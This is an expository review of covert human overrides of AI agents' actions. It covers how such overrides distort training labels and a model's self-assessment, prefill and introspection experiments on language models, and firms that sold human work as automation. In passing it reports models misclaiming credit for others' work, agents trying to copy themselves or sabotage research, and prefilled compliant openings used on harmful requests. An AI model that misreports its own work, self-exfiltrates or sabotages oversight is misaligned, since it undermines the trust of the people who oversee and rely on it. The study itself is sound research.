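Only the naive convention makes "pay" look better than careful holding. A much smaller penalty would prevent this, since anything above about 0.4 makes "hold" the better choice at this catch rate. If the reviewer caught everything, the penalty would have to exceed 0.5. The agent can also learn from a penalty when no harmful payment ever gets through. But each override has to be reported to the training program, even if the penalty is the only sign of it the agent gets.

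The review lists 17 general-purpose methods that change an action after the agent has chosen it. Six use a penalty, five use the naive convention and two record the executed action. The other four use a special algorithm, do no training or have no stated convention. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, adding a penalty improved training. Recording the executed action has a drawback for algorithms that learn only from their own current policy, because the substituted action didn't come from that policy.

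In an older experiment, described in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours. If the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and replaced the reward with a penalty for the attempted action. The researchers then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions and take over. The agent had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and in Road Runner its death rate fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001.

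For comparison, Saunders and colleagues penalized an agent for catastrophic actions without blocking them, and it never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the agent gradually forgot what it had learned about the bad action while avoiding it, and had to repeat the mistake. These are old algorithms on simple games, but the results point to a problem that correct labels don't solve. A payments agent that has learned to avoid "pay" may stop seeing examples of why it should, and its caution may fade after the reviewer has gone.

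In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) give their robots one policy for the task and another that takes over when danger is likely. They argue that if the task policy learned only from executed actions, it might keep proposing the same unsafe move, because it would never connect that move with what followed. For each takeover, they therefore record the proposed action instead of the executed one, so the task policy learns what happens when it proposes a dangerous action.

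In the payments example, by contrast, using the proposed action as the label taught the agent to be careless. That agent gains from being overridden because the reviewer does the checking for it, whereas a robot gains by not triggering a recovery manoeuvre if the manoeuvre carries it away from its goal. The choice of label also depends on how long the overseer stays. If the agent will always have the same backup, the proposed action is the sensible label, because it teaches the agent the value of its proposals with that backup in place. If the overseer will leave after training, the agent needs to learn what its actions are worth without her.

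Recent robotics research still uses several conventions for learning from human interventions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward and so doesn't need the human's correction to be close to the best action. Another method, HIL-SERL, stores human corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own recent experience. In the method *UniIntervene++* proposes, a second learning agent handles most interventions and decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to return control. A human can still take over as a last resort. Because the second agent is learning, the override rule changes during training, so the value of a proposal can change even if the task stays the same.

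### Language models trained on corrected outputs

Most of this work concerns robots, games and other simulated systems. How it applies to language models is inferred from the way developers train them. One common method, fine-tuning, adjusts a model to make the text in a set of examples more probable. Because this method needs no reward, the labels have a different effect.

Suppose the payments agent is a language model that proposes "pay" on 70% of suspicious invoices and "hold" on the rest. If a perfect reviewer overrides every "pay" and the company fine-tunes the model on the executed actions, the action in every example is "hold". A model that matched these examples would always hold, so it could learn from a reviewer who catches everything. An agent that learns from rewards could not do this with the same record. If the reviewer caught 99% of the "pay" proposals, a model that matched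 the examples would pay 0.7% of suspicious invoices.

Fine-tuning on the proposed actions would have almost no corrective effect. Companies can try to improve such data by keeping only the examples that ended well, but covert overrides would defeat this filter. Without a reviewer, it would remove every careless payment. With a reviewer who catches 99% of them, most careless proposals end well, and "pay" would still make up 69.8% of the remaining examples.

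Even when the training examples record the executed action, the model may not learn when to take it. Suppose the model always proposes "pay", and the reviewer changes this to "hold" only for the one invoice in twenty that she has identified as fraudulent by phone. If the examples leave out her phone call, the model can't tell which invoices to hold, and it would learn to hold about one in twenty more or less at random. Many models also write out their reasoning before they call a tool. If the reviewer changes only the tool call, the example contains an argument for paying followed by "hold", and fine-tuning on it would weaken the link between the model's stated reasons and its actions.

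Reinforcement learning on the same log has another problem, because many algorithms for language models assume that the model itself produced the recorded actions with roughly its current probabilities. In the example where the model holds 30% of the time but a perfect reviewer makes every entry "hold", the log contains more than three times as many holds as the model would have chosen. The training program can correct for this if it has both the model's probabilities and the override rule, but not if the company hides the overrides from it as well as from the model.

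### People who know that someone may intervene

People also have to decide whether an outcome reflects their own choice or someone else's interference. *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* (Dorfman and colleagues, 2019) studied this in two experiments, with 80 and 255 participants, in which hidden agents sometimes interfered with the results of people's choices. Participants learned less from bad outcomes than from good ones when the agent tended to cause bad outcomes, and the reverse when it tended to cause good ones.

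In the task, as a later brain-imaging study describes it, participants dig for gold in one of two mines. In one territory a bandit sometimes replaces the gold with rocks, and in another a tycoon sometimes leaves extra gold. In the imaging version, the better mine yielded gold 70% of the time and the worse one 30%, except on the 30% of trials when the bandit or tycoon secretly intervened. Participants knew how often they intervened but not when.

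The model that best explained their choices adds one term to a standard learning rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate) × ψ

The term ψ (psi) is the probability that the mine, not the hidden agent, produced the outcome. Suppose someone digs in the better mine in the bandit's territory and finds rocks. The bandit causes rocks on 30% of trials, and the mine produces them on 30% of the remaining 70%, or 21% of all trials. So ψ is 0.21 / 0.51, or about 0.41, and the person should learn less than half as much as usual from this outcome. If the person finds gold, ψ is 1, because the bandit never leaves gold.

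For *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning* (2021), Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues had 31 people do the task in a brain scanner. They compared two versions of this model with one that used a separate learning rate for each combination of territory and outcome. The version based on how often each participant thought the hidden agent had intervened had an 82% probability of being the most common in the population, compared with 0.1% for the model with separate learning rates. Activity in the dorsal striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, matched the difference between expected and actual reward after weighting by ψ, while activity in the ventral striatum matched the unweighted difference. They also found signs in the anterior insula of the belief about who caused the outcome. The sample was small, but the results suggest that the brain represents an outcome both with and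 without an adjustment for outside interference.

Children seem not to make that adjustment. Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, gave a similar task to 90 people aged 7 to 25. It had a millionaire who left gold, a robber who left rocks and a sheriff who left either at random. Participants of all ages tended to blame the robber for rocks and credit the millionaire for gold. But only the choices of adolescents and adults fitted models that used such beliefs in learning. A model that ignored the hidden agents best fitted the choices of children under 13, with a probability of 98%. Cohen and colleagues note that individuals varied within each age group, and that the children may have been less confident in their judgements of who was responsible.

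The participants differed from the payments agent in two ways. They knew that a hidden agent existed, and it changed the results of their choices without replacing the choices. An agent that doesn't know about the reviewer has no reason to reduce ψ below 1, so it treats her results as its own, as the children did with the gold and rocks. If it knew about her, the same rule would correct the mistake. A reward of 1 after proposing "pay" could only have come from an override, so ψ would be 0 and the agent would learn nothing about paying from it. A result of −10 could only have come from a real payment, so ψ would be 1 and the agent would learn that paying is worth −10, even from a record that named only proposed actions.

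Knowing about interference can also make it easier to excuse one's own mistakes. *The hidden agent of decision making*, an article by Cohen and Nussenbaum about the study, compares the robber to a harsh teacher. A student who blames the teacher for her poor grades may see no reason to change her study habits, even if those habits are the cause. The children's results suggest a different risk for AI agents, which is that a language model might correctly state that a reviewer changes some of its actions while its training algorithm still credits every result to the model.

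## How people and language models judge whether an altered output was theirs

People can show the opposite split, in which their behaviour reflects what they actually did but their reports are wrong. In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010), the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump asked skilled typists to type words while a computer secretly corrected some of their mistakes on the screen and inserted mistakes into some words they had typed correctly. The typists based their error reports on what the screen showed, taking credit for the computer's corrections and blame for the mistakes it inserted.

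Their typing speed, however, depended on what they had actually typed. Typists usually slow down briefly after a mistake, and these typists did so after mistakes that the computer had corrected but not after mistakes that it had inserted. Logan and Crump infer that typists check their work through two processes, one that compares the screen with the word they meant to type and another that monitors their keystrokes. The typists' reports relied on the screen even when the second process had correctly detected whether they had made a mistake.

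Secretly correcting a typist's error is a small covert override, in which the keystroke is the proposed action and the letter on the screen is the executed one. An overseer who only questioned the typists would conclude that they had missed the override, but timing their keystrokes would show that they had detected it at some level.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they defended a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the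 switched face had. The researchers call this choice blindness. Unlike the people digging for gold, who knew about the bandit, these participants had no reason to suspect interference. In a later experiment from the same group, people who had accepted a switched face became more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again.

During a long task, a language model's main evidence of what it has done is the transcript, which contains the conversation and the model's own earlier actions. The model has no physical sensation of acting to check the transcript against. If someone has altered the transcript, the model can reason correctly from it and still be wrong about what it did.

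### Inferring one's own character from an altered history

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyse a related error in sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize. An expert knows which one and always opens it, and a model learns from recordings of the expert. The model must then choose without knowing where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. In every recording, the opened box contained the prize, so if the model treats its own pick like one of the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1.

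Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. If θ (theta) is the location of the prize and *a* is the box chosen, the deluded model applies Bayes' rule to its own action:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) × P(θ) / P(a)

This is correct for the expert's choices, because they depend on θ. The model's choice doesn't depend on θ, so it should treat the choice as an intervention, written do(a):

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

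The probability that the prize is in box 1 therefore stays at one half until the model opens the box.

The error can persist even when the model receives the results of its choices. In another example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best but plays it only 60% of the time, and plays each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model plays machine 3 first. If it treats this play as the expert's choice, its probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 60%. If the machine then pays nothing, the probability falls only to 33%, which is still higher than before the play. If the model treats the play as an intervention, the same failure lowers the probability from 20% to about 8%. Ortega and colleagues print three runs of 20 plays for each method. The model that treated its own plays as the expert's settled on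 a wrong machine in two of its three runs, while the other model was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three.

They write about a model's own actions and do not discuss overseers. Their distinction can be extended to overrides, but the roles change. In the box example, the expert's choice carries information about the hidden fact, unlike the model's. When the hidden fact is the agent's own character, that information comes from the agent's choices rather than the overseer's.

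Suppose the payments agent starts with no firm view of its own character. It gives equal probability to being a careful author, who holds suspicious invoices 90% of the time, and a careless one, who holds them 20% of the time. Its transcript contains three holds, all of which an overseer inserted. If the agent reads them as its own, the probability that it is careful becomes

0.5 × 0.9³ / (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.2³) = 0.729 / 0.737, or about 98.9%

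If it reads them as interventions, the probability stays at 50%, because an overseer's actions are no guide to the agent's character.

The 50% figure applies if the overseer would have inserted a hold whatever the agent chose. But the payments reviewer steps in only when the agent proposes "pay". If the agent knew this and knew that she had inserted all three holds, it could infer that it had proposed "pay" three times. A careful agent would do that with probability 0.1³ and a careless one with probability 0.8³, so the probability that the agent is careful would fall to about 0.2%.

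| How the agent interprets the three holds | Probability that it is careful | Its forecast that it will choose "hold" next time |
|---|---|---|
| It chose them | 98.9% | 89% |
| An overseer inserted them regardless of its choices | 50% | 55% |
| The reviewer substituted each one for "pay" | 0.2% | 20% |

The agent could therefore reach almost any opinion of itself from the same three entries, depending on who it thinks wrote them. Inserted mistakes can make it underrate itself, because it takes the blame for them, as the typists did. If the reviewer wrongly changes one "hold" to "pay" and the agent thinks the payment was its own, the probability it assigns to being careful drops from 50% to 11%.

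Ortega and colleagues note that such delusions matter little when other observations reveal the hidden fact. An agent with many unaltered choices on record would soon learn whether it was careful, despite three false entries. But a reviewer who catches every careless payment removes the entries that would correct the agent's belief. Each additional hold multiplies the odds it assigns to being careful by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, so its false confidence grows the longer she works.

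Holding the belief may also make it true for a while. A language model learns to continue text as its apparent author would. If the payments agent did only this, it would choose "hold" 89% of the time after reading three inserted holds, up from 55% at the start, and would return to 55% in a new session with an empty transcript. A company that watched only long sessions could then mistake the effect of the reviewer's edits for a stable trait. If training had instead made the agent careless whatever its transcript contained, it would hold 20% of invoices and the belief would be false. Real models probably fall between these extremes.

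To avoid self-delusion, a system needs to distinguish interventions from other entries. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an ordinary symbol and its intervened version as two different symbols, even when they look the same. They also propose a training method in which the model acts, an expert reveals what they would have done in the same situation, and the model learns from the expert's answer without treating its own action as evidence. This method requires an expert to be available during training. A fixed set of recordings is generally not enough, because it doesn't show what the expert would have done after the model's mistakes.

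### An inserted word and an earlier state

A model may have some evidence beyond the words in its transcript. As it processes text, each layer of its network computes activations, numbers that represent what it has read so far, and later steps can use them. If these activations contain some information about what the model was about to write, they could be evidence of whether an output was its own, as keystrokes were for the typists.

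Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how Anthropic's Claude models judge altered outputs by using a prefill, which is text that someone else places in a model's turn as if the model had written it. He showed each model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then prefilled its reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

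They could have reached this answer by rereading the sentence and judging "bread" an unlikely reply, or by drawing on activations from before the reply. To find out, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern representing the concept. He added this pattern to the activations for the original sentence, before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then became more likely to accept "bread" as intended. In one example it made up a reason why the word had come to mind, then backed away from it because it was so odd. In another it gave a plausible reason and stuck to it, much like the people who defended a photograph they had not chosen.

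Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the concept that matched the forced word reduced denials more than adding an unrelated concept did. Adding the matching concept after the forced reply had no similar effect, so the model's answer depended on its state before the word appeared. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, to make sure the added concept had not just overwritten its reading of the text. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many other models showed it to some degree.

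The experiment is good evidence that earlier activations affect whether a model claims a word as its own, but weaker evidence that those activations contain an intention. The added pattern might instead make the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looks like a sensible reply when the model evaluates it. Lindsey accepts that there is a spectrum between working out the answer afresh and recalling a stored intention, and he emphasises that introspection in these models fails more often than it succeeds.

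This kind of check has an advantage and a serious limit in detecting covert overrides, though Lindsey tested neither. Editing a tool call doesn't change the text before it, so when the model rereads that text, it should compute the same activations as before, including any that favoured "pay", unless someone has removed its reasoning from the transcript. But those activations determine only the probabilities of its choices. If the agent would choose "hold" three times in ten, the activations are the same whether it chose "hold" or the reviewer inserted it. The check can therefore catch an inserted action that the agent would almost never have chosen, but not one it might well have chosen.

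### Disputes about what the models detect

Most criticism of Lindsey's work concerns another experiment, in which he told a model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, and it never reported one in 100 trials without an injection.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models often detected an injection without identifying the concept. Among coherent replies, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, but its rate of correct identification never exceeded 14%. When it named the wrong concept, the word was "apple" 75% of the time. Wrong guesses came earlier in the reply than right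 ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its reply, it detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less.

The researchers think the models really do detect that something is unusual, then guess what it is. They compare this to an influential theory of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They also found reasons for caution. At many layers, the models were as likely to report an injection into another model as into themselves. At one of the more reliable settings, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It reported its own injections more often than that, and the researchers conclude that part of the effect is genuine.

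*Introspection or entropy?*, an online post reporting tests on 14 open models, is more sceptical. It proposes that injecting a concept disturbs the network and makes the model less certain of any strongly held answer. A model asked whether it notices an injected thought normally favours "no", so losing certainty makes "yes" more likely. The same thing happens when it is asked whether the Earth is flat. Averaged over the 14 models, injections shifted answers to the question about thoughts no more than answers to factual questions, although some models showed large differences in each direction. Injection also makes the model more likely to write the injected concept, so a model that has answered "yes" may name the concept without any insight into its own state.

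In a further test, the author asked the models about one concept while injecting either that concept or a very different one. None of the models answered "yes" significantly more often when the concepts matched. The author then reversed the questions so that the usual answer was "yes". Injections often pushed the models towards "no", as the explanation predicts, but the results varied between models and the author could not explain all of them.

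These criticisms apply less to the prefill experiment. A general loss of certainty should make a model more likely to accept "bread" after any injection, but the matching concept had a larger effect than an unrelated one. That difference also suggests the model was sensitive to content, unlike the models in Lederman and Mahowald's tests. The two abilities may rely on different mechanisms, since Opus 4.1 was most sensitive to injections slightly past the middle layer in the prefill experiment and about two-thirds of the way through in the other experiment. *Introspection or entropy?* concedes that some models use earlier internal states to decide whether a prefilled output was theirs.

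In one test, Lederman and Mahowald used a prefill to replace the model's "Ok" at the start of the experiment with a stray word such as "Bread". Without an injection, neither model claimed to have detected one. A strange word in its own turn was therefore not enough to make a model report interference with its thoughts, although the researchers did not ask either model whether the word was its own.

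### Noticing inserted text and resisting it

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used insertions more plausible than a random word, which is easy to disown. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions about preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie or blockbuster games. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text favouring the option the model had not chosen, either as the model's reasoning, as the opening of its answer or as a complete answer earlier in the conversation.

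A model counted as detecting the insertion if, when asked afterwards whether any of its text had come from someone else, it answered that some had. It had to answer at once, without reasoning. A model counted as resisting the insertion if its final answer abandoned the inserted position. Resistance doesn't require the model to recognise the interference, because it may just return to its usual preference.

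Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned its own text.

| Where the text was inserted | Detected | Detected but followed anyway | Resisted without detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

When the insertion was the opening of an answer, Opus 4.5 usually went along with it, even if it later identified the text as foreign. When the insertion was an earlier answer, the model often changed its position but seldom said the text wasn't its own. Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across all the models (0.08).

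Detection and resistance also depended on different features of the text. Having another model rephrase the insertion without changing its argument raised the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it nearly fivefold, but had little effect on resistance. Resistance depended much more on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference, which multiplied the odds by 6.5 to 32 across the eight models. When the inserted text closely imitated Opus 4.5's normal answers, the model's detection rates fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero for the other two. Much of its ability to detect insertions therefore seems to consist of recognising its own style.

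This makes an override hard for a payments agent to spot, because a tool call that puts an invoice on hold has a fixed format and almost no style. If the reviewer changes one word in it, the agent has little to recognise except the choice itself.

Models that resisted an insertion often treated it as their own earlier mistake. In one case, Opus 4.5 reversed an inserted answer when asked for its final one, and explained that its first answer "leaned toward what sounds good socially", though it had never given that answer. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with questions about ethics and about a model's own goals. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, but its ability to identify the text as foreign fell to little better than chance. Like the typists, it could correct an error while still accepting the blame for it. It blamed the question or its own overthinking,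 and almost never suggested that someone else had written the text.

### How much the question helps

Stronger prompting raised detection considerably. Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model correctly identifies inserted text and how often it correctly identifies its own. Guessing scores 50%. For inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored 72% with the standard question in this comparison, 86% with a detailed explanation of what to look for, and 96% when it could reason before answering. For inserted earlier answers, its score had been close to 50%, and both changes raised it to about 70%. Asking only whether it had written every word, without mentioning tampering, lowered its score in every condition. Warning the model before it began its answer made it detect and resist tampering more often, but also caused some false alarms.

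The low rates in the main experiment therefore understate what Opus 4.5 can do when prompted to look for changes, but they may still be a fair guide to ordinary work, where nobody prompts it to. In a separate test, the researchers gave 14 models the same set of conversations, some with a replaced turn. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at telling replaced turns from originals. Given one of each, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. But when asked only to continue the conversations, the models almost never mentioned a replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

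Detection rates varied widely between models, and more capable models didn't always detect more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of inserted reasoning, far more than the larger Opus 4.5, while four of the eight models in the main experiment detected almost none. These results are not a reliable guide to how models released since then would do.

### Formatting clues and credit for success

Some of the models' successes came from side effects of the experimental setup. When Opus 4.5 explained why it thought someone had inserted its reasoning, it cited an unusual structure 97% of the time. The main clue was a visible marker around the reasoning, which the model rarely produces for casual questions. The researchers added the marker because they could not insert text into the model's hidden reasoning. For inserted openings and earlier answers, the model most often cited a difference in style. In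 half of its explanations about earlier answers, it also mentioned a contradiction with what it wrote next.

Contradictions could help an agent detect an override. If the payments agent argues for paying and the next call holds the payment, any model that checks for a mismatch can see it. To hide the override, a company would have to rewrite the reasoning too, which would mean inventing the agent's reasons as well as its action.

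When Wang and colleagues reloaded transcripts by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the test software added another clue, tags at the end of GPT-5.2's messages. The models received these tags, but people reading the transcripts in the viewer couldn't see them. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as proof that it had not written the text. Removing them changed its answers on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. On coding tasks, the change was smaller and in the opposite direction. An overseer who checks only the text on the screen could leave similar traces without knowing it.

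In the coding tasks, the researchers showed each model full attempts to fix real software bugs and asked whether it had written them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were biased towards success, and were more likely to claim attempts that had worked. In one case, Gemini claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the attempts, including most of its own successful ones.

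A model that claims success and disowns failure is judging who did the work partly by its quality. Its testimony is therefore least reliable in the usual covert override, where the reviewer replaces a bad action with a good one. If the agent shares this bias, it will tend to claim the reviewer's "hold" as its own and to disown its original "pay" if it ever sees a record of it. Both errors would make it look more careful than it is. The typists, by contrast, accepted blame for inserted errors as well as credit for corrections.

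Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which an AI agent had behaved badly, for example by trying to copy itself to another computer or sabotage research. The researchers had no examples of Opus 4.5 doing such things, so they could not tell whether it recognised that these transcripts were not its own or would have disowned any transcript of such behaviour.

### Intention and tampering

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied bad conduct and included a comparison that the 88% figure lacks. They gave 1,085 harmful requests to ten open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models answered freely in one condition and, in the other, continued from the opening of a compliant answer that the researchers had inserted. The researchers then asked Lindsey's question, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

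When the insertion changed whether a model refused, the models claimed the resulting answer as intended 25.3% of the time on average. To judge whether a model had recognised anything, Nguyen and colleagues subtracted its rate of claiming altered answers from its rate of claiming free ones. The difference was largest for Qwen3-14B, which claimed about 87% of its free answers and 13% of its altered ones. It was small or negative for models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. These models disowned their free answers about as often as their altered ones, so a low rate of claiming altered answers did not show that they recognised the changes.

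Whether the model meant its answer is also less clear than it was with Lindsey's single word, because the researchers supplied only the opening and the model wrote the rest. A model that says it meant the answer is wrong about the opening but may be right about most of the text. A covert override leaves less room for this doubt because the reviewer replaces the whole action.

The models' answers changed with the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, three of the larger Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not anyone had. One of them was Qwen3-14B, which had done best on the question about intention. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B could tell the two conditions apart to some extent with either question. A model can therefore call an answer an accident and still deny that anyone interfered with it. It can explain an unintended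 answer by blaming itself, as Opus 4.5 did when it called an inserted answer overthinking, but to report tampering it has to suspect someone else.

Models that disowned an answer mostly explained that it conflicted with their safety rules. To test whether this was the real reason, Nguyen and colleagues suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing harmful requests. The difference in how the models judged altered and free answers fell almost to zero. Suppressing a random pattern also reduced the difference in most cases, so refusal is probably not the only basis for the judgement. Still, the result suggests that these models disowned answers largely because the answers were of a kind they would refuse to write, and that they had little or no memory of having been interrupted.

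Refusal would not help the payments agent tell whether the hold was its own. Holding an invoice is harmless and breaks no safety rule, so a model that identifies inserted text by its harmfulness would have no basis for attributing the hold to someone else.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to train nine of the models to answer the question about intention correctly. The training could improve their accuracy on that question, but this did not carry over to the question about tampering. The training also made most of the models more likely to give a harmful answer after an inserted opening.

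## Who is blamed and credited when a human acts behind the machine

A payments agent can reread its earlier reasoning to help judge whether a hold was its own decision, but customers, investors and auditors usually see only what happened to the invoices. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invoices in a month and proposes 100 payments to fraudsters. A hidden reviewer changes 95 of these to "hold" and misses five. Outsiders count five errors, a rate of 0.5%, although the agent's own error rate is 10%. They also credit the agent with the 95 holds that the reviewer made.

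The number of visible errors is the number of risky proposals multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. Outsiders who don't know that share can't work out how many risky proposals there were.

| Situation, per 1,000 invoices | Risky proposals | Share caught | Errors that outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with a hidden reviewer | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| A better agent with no reviewer | 20 | 0% | 20 |
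| The first agent when its reviewer is tired | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| The first agent after its reviewer leaves | 100 | 0% | 100 |

A customer who compared the first two agents by their visible errors would buy the worse one. When the reviewer gets tired, the visible errors double even though the agent hasn't changed, and the customer might blame a software update. An update that did make the agent worse could also go unnoticed. If the update doubled the risky proposals to 200 and the reviewer worked harder and caught 195, outsiders would still see five errors.

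The agent also gets the blame for the reviewer's mistakes. If she wrongly holds ten genuine invoices, the suppliers will complain about the software.

### Human work sold as automation

*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a company that sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto told investors that the system had "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer, and "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but those rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In the version that ran on Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text, and a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India then entered the order. At first, workers entered every order this way. A newer version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed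 a person about 70% of the time.

Presto also claimed in five registration statements that its product eliminated human order taking. In January 2023, one of its executives objected internally that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". The SEC found that Presto had misled investors and ordered it to stop. Presto accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. An intervention rate means little unless the company says whose interventions it counts. For example, the company with the payments agent could truthfully report that its customers had to correct only 0.5% of payments without mentioning its own reviewer.

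*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025) makes more serious allegations about Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete online purchases by AI. Prosecutors allege that its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million while the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. He allegedly restricted access to an internal dashboard of automation figures and told employees that the data was a trade secret. The indictment charges him with securities fraud and wire fraud, but the law presumes him innocent.

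Both cases concern what investors were told, not what information diners, shoppers or the software had. They also differ from covert overrides because the workers mostly did a job the software could not do, so there was usually no proposed action to replace. A covert override may be harder for an investor to discover. The payments agent does process every invoice and propose an action, so a demonstration would look convincing.

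Robotaxis come closer to a true override. Tu.no's *«Selvkjørende» biler styres fra andre land* ("'Self-driving' cars are steered from other countries", August 2026) describes today's robotaxis as a kind of remote-controlled taxi, with "invisible" drivers in distant control rooms who each look after many cars at a time, using steering wheels or buttons. Waymo, one of the main operators, however, wrote in a 2024 post that its remote "fleet response" staff answer questions from the car, which stays in control of the driving. The difference affects who deserves credit for a smooth trip, because someone who steers the car replaces its action, while someone who tells it that a lane is closed gives it information.

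Passengers have little chance of telling which happened. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (July 2026) reported that US regulators were clearing the way for such cars, and that brake pedals could be removed next. A passenger can't take over driving a car without a steering wheel, so anyone who does must do it remotely. If an operator's safety statistics leave out remote help, they make the software look better than it is, just as the count of five errors does for the payments agent.

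### Verdicts on idle and active interveners

Psychologists and philosophers have tested how people assign blame when they do know about an intervener. In *Frankfurt and the folk*, Miller and Feltz (2011) ran two studies and found evidence against many philosophers' assumption that most people accept the principle of alternate possibilities. Participants judged agents responsible and blameworthy for bad actions even though the agents lacked the alternatives that the principle, or a close variant of it, requires.

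Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, adapted a story from that work for a survey in 20 countries. The story is structured like Fischer's voting example, but scientists with a hidden chip want a man called Martin to kill his friend Adam. Martin decides to kill Adam and does so without any interference. Among participants who understood the story, 82% said Martin acted freely, and the average blame rating was 5.90 out of 7. Participants in Asia gave lower ratings than those elsewhere.

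Of the 2,887 people who read the story, 362 (about one in eight) wrongly answered that the scientists had to interfere, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. If a company announced that it had a standby reviewer, some customers might similarly assume that the reviewer had made the decisions.

These verdicts may reveal little about people's philosophical views. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, 2024) reviews experiments in which the wording changes the answer. In one study, 86% of people asked in general terms said that no one in a deterministic universe could be fully responsible, but 72% of those told about a man there who murders his family held him fully responsible. One proposed explanation is that many people would hold someone responsible even for an act that fate had made unavoidable. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) found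 that moral judgements did not depend on general beliefs about free will but depended strongly on the particular person's perceived ability to choose. Martin's story fits this finding, since he makes a choice while the scientists only watch.

In *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005) tested interveners who do act. In their story, Bill learns that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers seize their plane and order Bill to shoot Frank, which he does. In some versions Bill had already decided to kill Frank and is glad to do it, while in others he had forgiven him and is horrified. The researchers also varied how constrained Bill was. Under moderate constraint he might have been able to resist, while under high constraint eight armed men made resistance hopeless. In the most extreme version, the hijackers inject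 him with a "compliance drug" and he watches his own hand fire the gun.

| Pressure on Bill | Responsibility if he wanted to kill Frank (1 to 7) | Responsibility if he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5.49 | 4.38 |
| High | 4.81 | 3.11 |
| Compliance drug | 3.25 | 2.25 |

In another experiment, people rated Bill's responsibility at 6.44 when nobody forced him. So the pressure lowered the responsibility people assigned him, but wanting the death raised it, even when the drug controlled his body. The drug experiment had only 48 participants, about eight for each version, so its exact figures are uncertain. Woolfolk and colleagues also suspect that some participants were unwilling to use the bottom of the scale.

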